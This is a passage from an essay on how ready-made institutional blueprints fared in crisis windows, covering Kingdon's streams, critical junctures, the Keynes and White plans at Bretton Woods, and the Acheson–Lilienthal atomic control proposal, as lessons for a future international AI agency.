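# Ready-made blueprints for international institutions and their use in a crisis, from Bretton Woods to AI

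## What is an institutional blueprint, and what is a crisis window?

Governments seldom agree to create international institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the International Atomic Energy Agency in calm times, because a new body requires money and limits their freedom of action. Many of today's bodies date from the years after a war, a financial collapse or an accident, and in several cases officials or scholars had already written down how such a body should work. Researchers and officials now have to decide whether to design an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) before governments are ready to found one, so it matters again whether those earlier drafts made any difference.

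An institutional blueprint is a written design for an institution that specifies at least its functions, powers, membership and decision rules before governments have agreed to found it. One example is the plan for a currency union that John Maynard Keynes wrote at the British Treasury during the Second World War.

Several other kinds of document resemble blueprints. A statement of principles sets out aims without designing an organisation to pursue them. For example, the AI Principles that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 call for AI systems to be transparent, robust and accountable. A contingency plan gives instructions to organisations that already exist. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, recommends several for AI, including protocols for shutting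 down a model and emergency powers with trigger conditions that governments define beforehand. A zero draft is the first full text put before negotiators, so governments must already have agreed to talk. Sweden and Zambia, which led the United Nations talks on the Global Digital Compact, circulated one in 2024.

The boundaries are slightly blurred. A blueprint becomes a zero draft when a chair puts it forward for negotiation. Wilkinson and colleagues also want "off-the-shelf" treaties, which diplomats would draft in advance and hold until states could adopt them. Such a treaty counts as a blueprint if it creates an institution, but not if it only bans certain uses of AI.

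### Kingdon's three streams

A crisis window is a limited period after a shock when governments will consider institutions they would otherwise refuse. The idea draws on three theories that deal mainly with national politics.

The political scientist John Kingdon published the best known of them in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He started from a 1972 model by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that the three rejected the idea that decisions pass through identifiable stages. In their "garbage can" model, an organisation contains, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon sorted the contents into three streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for attention. In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise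 and rework ideas. The political stream consists of the changes in mood, government and pressure that give policymakers a motive to act. Each stream runs at its own pace, and a window opens when the three can be joined. Policy entrepreneurs join the streams. They invest time, energy and resources in a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

The argument for drafting early is that attention can jump to a new problem overnight, while a workable proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. This is partly because specialists have to get used to the idea, a process Kingdon called softening. By the time the window opens, he wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Cairney (2018) bases his practical advice in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* on that sentence, and recommends having the solution ready before looking for the problem.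 Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone has used them.

How far this applies to diplomacy is uncertain. Cairney discusses a list of 41 studies that apply Kingdon's ideas, and only eight of them concern international bodies, including the European Union. He also describes exceptions that weaken the case for long preparation. Governments can import proposals that specialists elsewhere have already softened. A crisis deep enough to discredit the established experts can remove the need for softening altogether, as Peter Hall found in Britain. Policymakers in a hurry also often choose a vague proposal, so the window closes with a broad commitment but no working design.

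Rigour is also a problem. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but their coders judged that only 334 applied it. Critics complain that researchers who do apply it use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. "Window" is easy to misuse in this way because anyone can look back at a change and say that a window preceded it. The term also covers more than crisis windows, which require a shock. In Canada, for example, elections were the most frequent source of windows.

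Outside political science, people usually meet the argument in a line from the economist Milton Friedman. When a crisis occurs, he wrote, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He wrote this in the preface he added in 1982 to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), although some, including the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), date it to 1962. Friedman claimed less influence for books than his admirers tend to. In the same preface, he attributed the shift in opinion since the 1950s to experience (the Vietnam War, inflation, Britain's economic troubles) and explicitly not to books, including his own. Of the fourteen government activities he had listed as unjustified, only peacetime conscription had ended. He thought books were useful for keeping options open until circumstances forced a change.

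### Focusing events and critical junctures

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a sudden push that brings a problem to notice, which could be a disaster or crisis, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland has spent much of his career narrowing the term. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups then fought to widen or contain the issue. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and harmful, affects an identifiable community, and becomes known to the public and officials at the same time. People who work on AI risk often call such an event a warning shot.

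The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until they see what follows. Birkland looked for effects over about two years. In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he stresses that an event doesn't guarantee policy change. Supporters of change quickly link their proposal to the disaster, while opponents try to delay, hoping that alarm will give way to a discussion of costs. He also withdraws part of his earlier view, that disasters teach people what the real problem is. Large events become symbols, which each side interprets to suit itself. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 revived debates about nuclear power in Japan, Europe and the United States, and those debates reached different conclusions. This is a problem for anyone trying to found an international body, because the window has to open in several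 capitals at once, including those of every veto player (a state or legislature whose refusal is enough to stop the agreement).

The third theory concerns what lasts. Historians of institutions often describe long stable periods broken by short periods of change, which they call critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define these as relatively short periods with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". "Short" is relative to how long the result lasts, so a decade may count as a juncture if the result lasts a century. A period can also be a juncture for one institution but not another, as when a war opens the monetary system to change but leaves the law of the sea as it was.

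Two of their points matter for judging blueprints. One is that a critical juncture need not end in change. If leaders seriously considered a new institution and could have created it, but returned to the old arrangement, that was still a critical juncture. A researcher who leaves out such cases will overestimate the importance of whatever the successes had in common. A history that covers only the drafts that became organisations makes this mistake.

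The other point is that choices during a juncture are open mainly to those powerful enough to make them. Capoccia and Kelemen give the example of driving on the right, a rule that Paris introduced in 1794 and Napoleon's conquests carried to much of Europe. They contrast this with the island imagined by economists who write about lock-in, where drivers drift towards one side of the road through many small chance events. Capoccia (2016), in *Critical junctures*, lists the short-term politics worth examining, including efforts to build coalitions for reform and battles over ideas. A written design may help with either, but only if somebody with influence takes it up.

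A focusing event is the shock, and the crisis window is the period after it when governments will listen. The window is also a critical juncture if choices made in it could have lasting effects. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the window closes when attention moves on, authority returns to where it was, interests become entrenched, or another crisis arrives.

### Four ways a draft could matter

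The most obvious benefit of a ready-made blueprint is that it saves time. This matters a great deal if governments will listen for a year and a competent text takes eight months to write, but much less if they will listen for five years. The benefit therefore depends on how long governments will listen and how long the drafting takes, both of which a historian can usually estimate. The claim that a blueprint saved crucial time fails wherever officials managed to write a good text within the crisis window.

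A draft can also serve as the starting text for bargaining. Negotiators who start from a document argue about its clauses, and whatever nobody attacks tends to stay. One would therefore expect the treaty to keep some of the draft's wording and structure. It is easy to overestimate a draft's influence from this overlap, though, because a powerful government can usually get its own draft considered and might have got the same terms without one.

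Agreement among experts may matter more than the blueprint's text, though it does not bind their governments. In the process Kingdon calls softening, people from different ministries and countries work through a proposal, drop what cannot work and come to see the rest as normal. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) distinguishes the communities of experts who define a problem, the groups attached to a particular policy tool, and the coalitions that fight for a policy. If a blueprint's drafters all came from one of these groups, or from one country, it has probably had little softening.

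The last way a blueprint can have an effect is through the people who work on it. Over years of design work, they learn the subject and get to know each other, and some of them later run the institution. A draft may therefore matter even if none of its text is used. In their case studies, Wilkinson and colleagues found that responses to crises went best where institutions, expertise and monitoring systems already existed. This finding fits the explanation above, but it fits the rival strategy of building small institutions step by step just as well.

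### What would have happened without the draft?

The test for all four is the same: what would probably have happened had the crisis come and no draft existed? The effect of a draft on some outcome, say the founding of a body with powers of inspection, is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(outcome, given the crisis and the draft) − P(outcome, given the crisis and no draft)

Only one of the two situations ever occurred, so the second term is a judgement, though it can be a disciplined one. Capoccia and Kelemen pass on rules for this kind of "what if" history. The historian should change as little of the record as possible, consider only options that the actors had in front of them and narrowly rejected, and avoid tracing consequences so far ahead that other conditions could not have stayed the same.

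They also suggest a rough measure of how much a juncture mattered. If P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the probability afterwards, the score is (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁). A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33, and one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05. (A second factor, omitted here, gives more weight to effects that last long relative to the juncture.) They offer the formula as an aid to thought and don't expect historians to calculate scores. It is still a useful check on the assumption that a draft was decisive because its sentences fill the final treaty. If the leading powers were going to found the body anyway, the draft may have changed the probability of a founding very little but the probability of a particular voting rule a lot. The outcome therefore has to be specified before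 the measure can be applied.

Without the draft, the same officials facing the same crisis would presumably have written something, so the realistic alternative is usually a later and hastier text. A harder problem is that drafts do not appear at random. Strong states commission designs for institutions they already want, so the draft and the institution may both result from the same interest.

Comparing crises helps with this, because a draft was ready in some and not in others, so what is hypothetical in one case may have happened in another. However, the cases are not fully independent, because later drafters know how earlier efforts ended and adjust.

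### Three dates

Much loose argument about preparedness comes from confusing when drafting began, when the shock occurred and when negotiation opened. In one American example, drafting came first, then the shock, then negotiation, which is the order that advocates of early drafting hope for. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 blog post on AI policy, gabsherm notes that a federal commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and that Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

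The same post cites the 2008 bank rescue as a parallel case, but it confuses two Treasury documents when it describes a three-page proposal written months before the crisis. Treasury officials wrote a longer memorandum on rescue options in April 2008, but the three-page bill dates from September, within a week of the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers. Whether the memorandum was written before the crisis or in response to it depends on whether the crisis began with Lehman's failure or in August 2007, when credit markets seized up.

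The best-known international blueprints have the same ambiguity. Keynes began his plan in 1941, two years into the war and three years before the Bretton Woods conference. The American proposals for atomic control were finished in March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima and three months before the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission first met. Both designs were ready when negotiations opened, but not when the crisis began. They are evidence about the value of drafting quickly once a crisis has begun, and only indirect evidence about the value of drafting before one.

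## What did Keynes and White draft, and how much of it survived Bretton Woods?

Keynes, in London, and Harry Dexter White, the chief international economist at the US Treasury, both wanted an international body that would lend to countries in deficit. A country that buys more abroad than it sells has to cover the difference with gold or foreign currency. When its reserves run low, it can cut spending at home, devalue its currency, or restrict imports and ration foreign currency. In the 1930s many governments devalued and imposed restrictions, which took export markets away from other countries, and some of those retaliated. Keynes and White wanted the loans to give countries time to adjust without such measures, but they disagreed about how much the body should lend, how freely, and whether countries in surplus should have to adjust as well.

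### Two drafts written separately

Keynes's work began as counter-propaganda in November 1940, when the British Ministry of Information asked him to answer a German minister, Walther Funk, who had proposed a postwar financial order that Germany would dominate. This account comes from *The Bretton Woods Debates* (Mikesell 1994), a memoir by an economist who joined White's division in 1942 and sat in on many of the later negotiations. Keynes circulated a first draft of his plan within the British Treasury on 8 September 1941, according to the IMF's documents volume (1996), and ministers received a fourth draft in February 1942. The British embassy passed a version to Washington that August.

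According to Treasury legend, the American plan began when Henry Morgenthau, the Secretary, dreamed about an international currency on the night of 13 December 1941 and rang White the next morning to ask for a memorandum. On 30 December White handed him an outline of a stabilization fund and a bank. White produced it in about two weeks, but he had earlier work to draw on. He had helped prepare a proposal for an Inter-American Bank in 1940, and the Treasury already ran its own exchange fund. A colleague later recalled an outline from the summer or early autumn of 1941. The first complete draft reached White's staff in March 1942, and he redated it to April.

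Neither man had seen the other's proposal when he wrote his own, but they had similar ideas about timing. White wanted the new agencies running by the end of the war. Keynes (1942), in *Proposals for an International Clearing Union*, doubted that governments would ever work out a comprehensive scheme except "through a single act of creation". He thought the unity and hope that came with victory would make this possible. His view is close to the idea of a crisis window, except that he could see roughly when his would open, while people who draft plans for a future accident can't.

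### Keynes's clearing union

When one customer of a bank pays another customer of the same bank, the bank reduces one account and increases the other, without any cash leaving the bank. Keynes proposed the International Clearing Union as a bank of this kind for central banks, with accounts in a new unit called bancor. Bancor had a value in gold, which the Union could change. A country could exchange gold for bancor but had no right to convert it back. Because balances could only move between members' accounts, the Union could never run short of money to honour a payment, so it could lend without collecting any capital first.

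Each member could overdraw its account up to a limit, its quota. In the published plan, Keynes suggested 75% of the value of the country's average annual exports plus imports before the war. The Union's powers over a borrower grew as it used up the quota:

- A member needed permission to add more than a quarter of its quota to its overdraft in one year.
- Before letting an overdraft pass half the quota, the Governing Board could require a devaluation, controls on money leaving the country, or the surrender of some gold.
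- If the overdraft stayed above three-quarters for a year, the Board could ask the member to reduce it, and could declare it in default after two more years.

Keynes's February 1942 draft was unusual in placing obligations on countries in surplus. One country's surplus is another's deficit, and Keynes argued that if creditors stay passive, the system may put an intolerably heavy burden on debtors, which are already the weaker party. A member whose surplus averaged more than half its quota over a year would have to discuss remedies with the Board. These included expanding credit at home, raising the value of its currency, cutting tariffs and lending abroad, but the member would make the final decision.

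It also had to pay. The charge was 1% a year on the part of the average balance above a quarter of the quota, and another 1% on the part above half. With a quota of 1,000 and an average surplus of 600, this comes to:

1% × (600 − 250) + 1% × (600 − 500) = 3.5 + 1.0 = 4.5 a year

A country with an overdraft of 600 would owe the same amount. The rule was in the 1942 text, and Riddle (1943), in *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*, found it unchanged in the published version. The charge was only 0.75% of the balance, and a surplus country could avoid it by lending the money to a country in deficit. Keynes did not consider the charges essential. He valued them mainly as a sign that the Union disapproved of large surpluses as much as large deficits. Riddle thought it "difficult to imagine" the United States, or any other likely creditor, agreeing to them.

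### White's stabilization fund

White's International Stabilization Fund held money from the start because each member paid in a quota, partly in gold and partly in its own currency or government securities. A country short of dollars, for example, could then buy them from the Fund with more of its own currency, and was supposed to buy that currency back when its reserves recovered. In economic terms this is a loan. Mikesell suspects that structuring it as a currency exchange helped hide this from some of the public. The structure also avoided a 1934 law that prohibited loans to governments in default on American loans.

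This structure capped the United States' possible loss at the amount of its quota. White had in mind an American quota of $2.5 to $3 billion, about the size of the exchange fund that the Treasury already held and could contribute without a new appropriation. Congress could block the plan, so White shaped the design with Congress in mind from an early stage.

White was much less restrained elsewhere in the April 1942 draft. The Fund could disapprove a member's monetary or price policy if it would seriously upset the member's balance of payments. Members had to remove most exchange controls within a year, start cutting tariffs, and get the Fund's consent for export subsidies. Changing any exchange rate required three-quarters of the votes, and the United States expected to hold more than a quarter, so it could have blocked any member's devaluation. The companion bank could finance food relief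 and a corporation to develop raw materials, and could issue its own notes. Its members had to subscribe to a "magna carta" of human rights.

Most of this was dropped before any foreign government negotiated over it. The State Department, for example, wanted trade policy for a separate organisation (which never opened), and White readily gave up powers that belonged to other departments. Mikesell is more interested in how little those departments changed the basic plan. A cabinet committee had decided early on to work from the Treasury's text, and until early 1943 there was hardly another plan to consider. This is good evidence that a draft can gain influence by being the first one available. But Mikesell also credits Morgenthau's closeness to President Roosevelt, and the two effects are hard to separate.

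White's design had a technical weakness that the British kept pointing out. Under Keynes's plan, a country was in debt or credit with the Union as a whole, so a surplus with one partner could offset a deficit with another. White's Fund instead sold a particular currency to cover a deficit with a particular country, so a member might need to borrow even though its overall trade was in surplus. The Fund might also run out of the currency everyone wanted, presumably the dollar. In early 1943 White added a clause allowing the Fund to ration a scarce currency. The clause embarrassed the American delegation because it allowed discrimination against one country's currency in a plan meant to end discrimination. White argued that the Fund would never need to declare the dollar scarce, but he did not explain how it would avoid this.

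### From two plans to one statement

Newspapers described both plans in March 1943, and the two governments published them on 7 and 8 April. Morgenthau sent the American text to 37 countries and invited their experts to Washington (Young 1944, *Conference at Bretton Woods Prepares Plans For International Finance*). Representatives of 19 countries met there in June for exploratory talks.

By then the clearing union was already in trouble, mostly because of a calculation of how much bancor the United States could end up holding. World exports and imports had averaged about $50 billion a year before the war, and quotas set at three-quarters of that would total about $38 billion. If the American quota was $8 billion and every other country borrowed to its limit from the United States, the United States would hold $30 billion in bancor. Riddle, who left out the enemy states, put the theoretical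 maximum at nearly $26 billion, but added that nothing like this would happen in practice. British negotiators replied that other countries would have surpluses too, that Washington could restrain its own exports, and that the Board could act against heavy borrowers. The two sides also looked for a cap on how much bancor a creditor had to accept, but found none that worked, because confidence in bancor would weaken as a large creditor approached the cap. American officials were in any case convinced that Congress would reject the principle.

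Canada, China and France also proposed plans, but none became a basis for negotiation. Canada's, published in July 1943, was for an International Exchange Union with a capital of $8 billion and the right to call on members for loans of up to half their quotas. It resembled White's plan so closely that Riddle saw no need to analyse it. The Chinese and French proposals came a little later. Mikesell says that the negotiators had time to debate only two plans, and that most of the other industrial countries were represented by exiled governments with little influence. This particularly hurt France. Canada had more influence because its experts stayed in the talks and often mediated between the Americans and the British. Its delegation was one of the three that went to Bretton Woods with an agreed framework and largely imposed it on the rest.

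In June 1943 the British and Americans decided to write a joint statement for an international conference to consider. From then on they were amending White's plan. Keynes led the British team through nine meetings in Washington between 15 September and 9 October, and the two sides continued negotiating by post and cable until April 1944.

Keynes first tried to recover the clearing union by revising White's text, which used a unit called unitas, worth $10, only for keeping accounts. Keynes proposed that members draw unitas from the Fund and that all of them accept it as payment. White saw this as the clearing union under another name, and the two sides agreed to drop unitas.

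The harder argument was about conditions. Keynes wanted countries to be able to count on the Fund's money, since a government that might be refused would keep its trade restrictions as insurance. He proposed limiting only the amounts. A member could buy foreign currency worth up to 25% of its quota each year, until the Fund's holdings of the member's own currency reached 200% of the quota. In October White's side accepted both numbers but kept a power to cut off a member that was misusing the Fund. Keynes asked for a guarantee that the Fund would not use it until its holdings passed 166% of the quota, and White refused. The two sides also left it unclear whether the Fund could challenge a member's claim that it needed the currency.

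The Americans conceded more on other points. They agreed to give countries more freedom to change their exchange rates and to let them keep exchange controls for a transition period after the war. Britain gave up less in return than it might seem, because it had already promised in its wartime aid agreement with the United States to end trade discrimination. The experts published their Joint Statement in April 1944. It didn't commit any government or cover the bank.

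### What survived

The table compares the two plans with the Articles of Agreement that the conference adopted in July 1944. Most of the figures for the plans come from Riddle. The text of the Articles is in the U.S. Department of State's *Final Act and Related Documents* (1944), and the quotas and voting shares come from Young.

| | Keynes's plan (April 1943) | White's plan (revised, July 1943) | Final Articles (July 1944) |
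|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Overdraft limits of about $30 billion in total; nothing paid in | At least $5 billion, paid in | $8.8 billion, paid in |
| American liability | No fixed limit; nearly $26 billion in theory | The American quota, probably $2–3 billion | The American quota, $2.75 billion |
| Surplus countries | Pay charges and must discuss remedies | Pay nothing; the Fund reports on a scarce currency and shares it out | Pay nothing; if the Fund declares a currency scarce, members may restrict dealings in it |
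| Exchange-rate changes | One cut of up to 5% allowed to a country in lasting deficit; otherwise the Board must agree | Up to 10% after consultation in the first three years; later changes need three-quarters of the votes | The Fund may not object to the first 10%; beyond that it must agree if the change corrects a "fundamental disequilibrium" |
| Voting | By quota, and so by pre-war trade: British Empire 35% (Britain alone 16%), United States 14% | 100 votes each plus one per $1 million of quota; no country above 20% | 250 votes each plus one per $100,000 of quota; United States 28%, Britain 13.4% |

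The Fund follows White's structure. Members pay in a fixed amount, the Fund lends from what it holds, and no creditor has an open-ended obligation. The conference dropped Keynes's bancor, overdrafts and charges on surpluses. Boughton (2024) concludes in *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* that the conference adopted what was essentially the White plan.

Keynes's influence is easier to see in the details. The annual borrowing limit of a quarter of the quota had been in his drafts since February 1942. The exchange-rate rule is looser than in either published plan, and it bars the Fund from rejecting a necessary devaluation because of the member's domestic policies. The Spectator (1944) described the compromise as "White very much whittled down". That also seems fair when the Articles are compared with White's draft of April 1942, which would have given the Fund powers over tariffs and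 monetary policy.

Some of the similarity is misleading because the quotas differed so much in size. Under the final Articles, a country with a quota of 1,000 that paid in 250 in gold and 750 in its own currency could normally buy 250 of foreign currency a year until the Fund held 2,000 of its currency. That came to 1,250 over five years, or 1,000 more than the gold it had contributed. With the same quota, Keynes's clearing union would have given it an overdraft of 1,000, available over four years. But Riddle's estimates imply a British quota of around $4.8 billion in the clearing union, compared with $1.3 billion in the Fund.

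Keynes would have charged surplus countries, but the Fund charged them nothing and could pay them. Borrowers paid a fee of 0.75% on each purchase and an annual charge on larger debts, which rose with the size of the debt and the time it was outstanding. If the Fund distributed a profit, the first share went to members whose currencies had been in demand. They received 2% of the amount by which the Fund's holdings of their currency had fallen below 75% of their quota. Suppose a country had a quota of 1,000 and other members bought 600 of its currency, reducing the Fund's holdings from 750 to 150. The country would receive 12, whereas Keynes would have charged it 4.5 on a surplus of the same size.

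The voting rules also shifted in favour of the United States. White's plan as first published capped each member at 25% of the votes, according to The Spectator (1943), and his revision lowered the cap to 20%. The final Articles gave the United States 28%. Any change in quotas needed four-fifths of the votes, so the United States could block it alone. Explanations of why White's structure prevailed usually start from the same imbalance of power. Boughton (1998), in *Harry Dexter White and the International Monetary Fund*, attributes this to American economic and political power rather than to White's superior intellect.

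A few rejected ideas came back much later. In 1969 governments authorised the Fund to create special drawing rights, an international reserve asset, which Mikesell thinks Keynes's proposal for unitas clearly anticipated. White had come round to a similar idea shortly before his death in 1948, when he drafted an amendment that would have let the Fund create its own reserves. Young's rival plan for the bank, written at the State Department, would have let it lend to private firms without a government guarantee. The other departments rejected this, but the International Finance Corporation began making such loans after 1956. In these cases the drafts clearly did not help anyone use the opportunity of 1944, and it is uncertain how much the later designers relied on them.

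### What the conference had left to decide

American experts met in Atlantic City on 15 June 1944 to prepare for the conference, and experts from fifteen or sixteen other countries joined them (Young and Mikesell disagree on the number). The delegations proposed about seventy amendments. Mikesell admits that he and the other Treasury economists were more interested in finding arguments against the amendments than in judging their merits.

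The meeting made more progress on the bank, which had received only one day in the autumn talks with Britain. On the voyage across the Atlantic, the British and other delegations had written a "Boat Draft" in which the bank would mainly guarantee private loans. Members would pay in only 20% of their capital, and the rest would back the guarantees. The Americans accepted this. The Fund took British and American experts about ten months to negotiate before the conference, while the bank took a few weeks of serious attention. The bank was less controversial, and the same people worked on both, but the comparison still suggests that a conference can adopt a text with little prior agreement if no important government objects to its main idea.

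The conference ran from 1 to 22 July 1944, with 44 countries and more than 700 delegates. White chaired the commission on the Fund and Keynes the one on the bank. The invitations had limited discussion of the Fund to the terms of the Joint Statement, and the American, British and Canadian delegates quickly rejected motions that went against it. American technicians, some of whom served as the conference's secretariat, kept other conflicting proposals out of the text. Mikesell calls Bretton Woods a drafting meeting and says the democratic procedure was a facade. He believes the issues were so complex that 44 delegations could have accomplished little without the earlier agreement. If he is right, the Joint Statement saved the conference time, and the two original plans mattered there mainly because they had led to it.

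This was close to the procedure Keynes had recommended in 1942. He wanted Britain and the United States to write the charter between them and then invite others, to avoid the "delays and confused counsels of an international conference". White preferred to bring more governments into preparatory meetings. The two powers did settle most of the substance between them, but mostly on White's terms.

Each country's quota determined how much it paid into the Fund, how much it could borrow and how many votes it had, and governments also cared about their place in the ranking. White's July 1943 draft listed the factors in the quota formula but not their weights. Although the draft was detailed, this omission left it incomplete as a blueprint, because nobody could work out from it who would control the Fund.

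There was a formula by then, and Mikesell had written it. In April 1943 White asked him for one that would produce certain results: about $2.9 billion for the United States, half that for Britain, slightly less for the Soviet Union, and somewhat less again for China. These were Roosevelt's four main allied powers, and the President and the Secretary of State had agreed on the ranking. White said he didn't care where France came. Mikesell took four days and tried dozens of combinations before he arrived at this:

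quota = (2% of national income + 5% of gold and dollar reserves + 10% of average imports + 10% of the maximum variation in exports) × (1 + average exports ÷ national income)

A country with a national income of 10,000, reserves of 1,000, imports and exports of 1,000 each, and a variation of 500 would get a quota of (200 + 50 + 100 + 50) × 1.1 = 440. National income accounts for half of the bracketed sum, but most countries had no official figure for it. Mikesell made his own estimates and admits to "a certain amount of freedom" with them. Even so, the formula gave China only $350 million, while an honest calculation for France would have given $700 to 800 million. The Treasury overrode the formula, and by January 1944 its list had China at $600 million and France at $500 million.

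At Bretton Woods, a committee of fifteen countries received a revised list of quotas without the formula, which White had told Mikesell not to reveal. More than half of the delegates objected, and several demanded to know where the numbers came from. Mikesell gave what he calls a rambling twenty-minute seminar on the factors involved. Louis Rasminsky of Canada, who had promised the Americans his support beforehand, then said he was satisfied and moved to accept the list. The real bargaining took place in private. The Soviet quota was $763 million under the formula but ended at $1.2 billion. China received $550 million and France $450 million.

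Pierre Mendès France, the head of the French delegation, stopped Mikesell in the hotel's main hall to ask how this was possible. Morgenthau explained that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place, which made Mendès France angrier. France, Australia, India and Iran kept their objections on the record to the end. Mikesell came to think that the secrecy had been a mistake, since delegates who knew the formula could have supplied better data. He would also have used separate quotas for contributions, borrowing and votes. Riddle had similarly advised in 1943 that the technical question of size be kept apart from the political question of control.

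Some questions remained open after July, including where the two institutions would be based and what their executive directors would do. The American government settled them itself, and the first meeting of the Fund and the bank, at Savannah in March 1946, adopted the American decisions.

The last dispute of the conference was with the Soviet Union. Its delegation wanted a $1.2 billion quota in the Fund, which carried borrowing rights, but would subscribe no more than $900 million to the bank. To keep one of the four powers from withdrawing, White got permission to raise the American subscription to the bank from $2.75 billion to $3.175 billion, and Canada and China also increased theirs. At the closing session, Morgenthau announced that the Soviet government had just agreed to subscribe the full $1.2 billion to the bank. The Soviet delegates signed the Final Act, but their government never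 joined either institution.

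## Why did the Acheson–Lilienthal report not produce an atomic authority?

The International Monetary Fund could go ahead without the Soviet Union, but a system for controlling atomic weapons would achieve little without the country most likely to build the next bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, including on Soviet territory. Ten of the twelve members of the United Nations (UN) Atomic Energy Commission approved a version of the proposal that December, but governments never created the authority.

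The design came from a State Department study known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson was Under Secretary of State. David Lilienthal chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and power plants.

### Seven weeks of drafting

An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. In November the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission on it. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, appointed a committee under Acheson on 7 January 1946 to study safeguards. Acheson (1946) explained in his letter of transmittal for the report that the members soon decided they couldn't specify safeguards without a plan to attach them to. On 23 January they appointed five consultants, led by Lilienthal, to write one. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer,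 who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric.

The consultants finished on 16 March. The introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) says they had worked on it almost full-time for more than seven weeks. The text was ready for the negotiations but came seven months after Hiroshima. Five of those months passed before Byrnes appointed a committee.

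Some of the report's ideas were older. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They suggested sharing scientific information freely and having an international organisation carry out inspections, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of this episode's lessons for AI and similar technologies. In the Franck report of June 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory warned of an arms race and discussed rationing uranium ore as one way to prevent it. In November 1945 Bush proposed introducing international control in stages, with the United States giving up its bombs at the end. He and Conant then served on Acheson's committee, as did General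 Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

These earlier papers were sketches, partly because the Manhattan Project was secret. Until Hiroshima, only people with access to it could have written anything better.

The consultants began with no preferred solution and expected only to list options. Their views were far apart at first, but after a month they agreed on the essentials. They thought others would also agree after studying the facts as closely. This process resembles what Kingdon called softening, but only five Americans had gone through it, and they could not publish some of the facts that had persuaded them.

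### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected the common reaction to Hiroshima, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. The consultants began with the same idea but unanimously rejected it. A peaceful atomic industry and a bomb programme use the same mines and many of the same plants. If countries ran these themselves, inspectors would have to find out whether a legal plant was secretly serving an illegal purpose. The report cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. They would have to check individual people as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.

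The consultants doubted that good scientists would want to work as inspectors. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were watching, and could not look for processes they had never heard of. Above all, countries would still be rivals, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear work from individual countries. If only that body may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends to do with the ore, so inspectors only have to find the mine. The consultants admitted that a country could hide one site, but thought a whole programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to conceal.

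### What the Atomic Development Authority would do

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority. To divide the work between it and national governments, they classed an activity as dangerous if it helped solve one of three problems: obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or making these into a weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reserves four kinds of activity for the Authority:

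- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, so the Authority would study explosives to be the first to learn of any discovery that made a safe activity dangerous.

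Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers, build small research reactors and eventually run power reactors, but they would need a licence and would lease their fuel from the Authority. The Authority's own plants would make all of this fuel and, as a by-product, generate about as much electricity as the licensed reactors, so about half of any atomic power industry would be international. The consultants did not want the Authority to own the rest, because they thought a complete monopoly would be so irksome that countries might stop supporting the plan.

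*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that the Authority could not defend a plant against the army of the country it stood in, and that any UN guard would be a token. Instead, the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know immediately, and the report estimates that the government would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. The other powers would have similar plants at home and could use that year to prepare. Security would therefore depend on several countries being able to rearm at about the same speed.

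The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed distributing atomic plants among countries, which offered the Soviet Union some benefit because every major plant was then in the United States. But the Soviet Union would receive its share only after the Authority existed and had built plants there.

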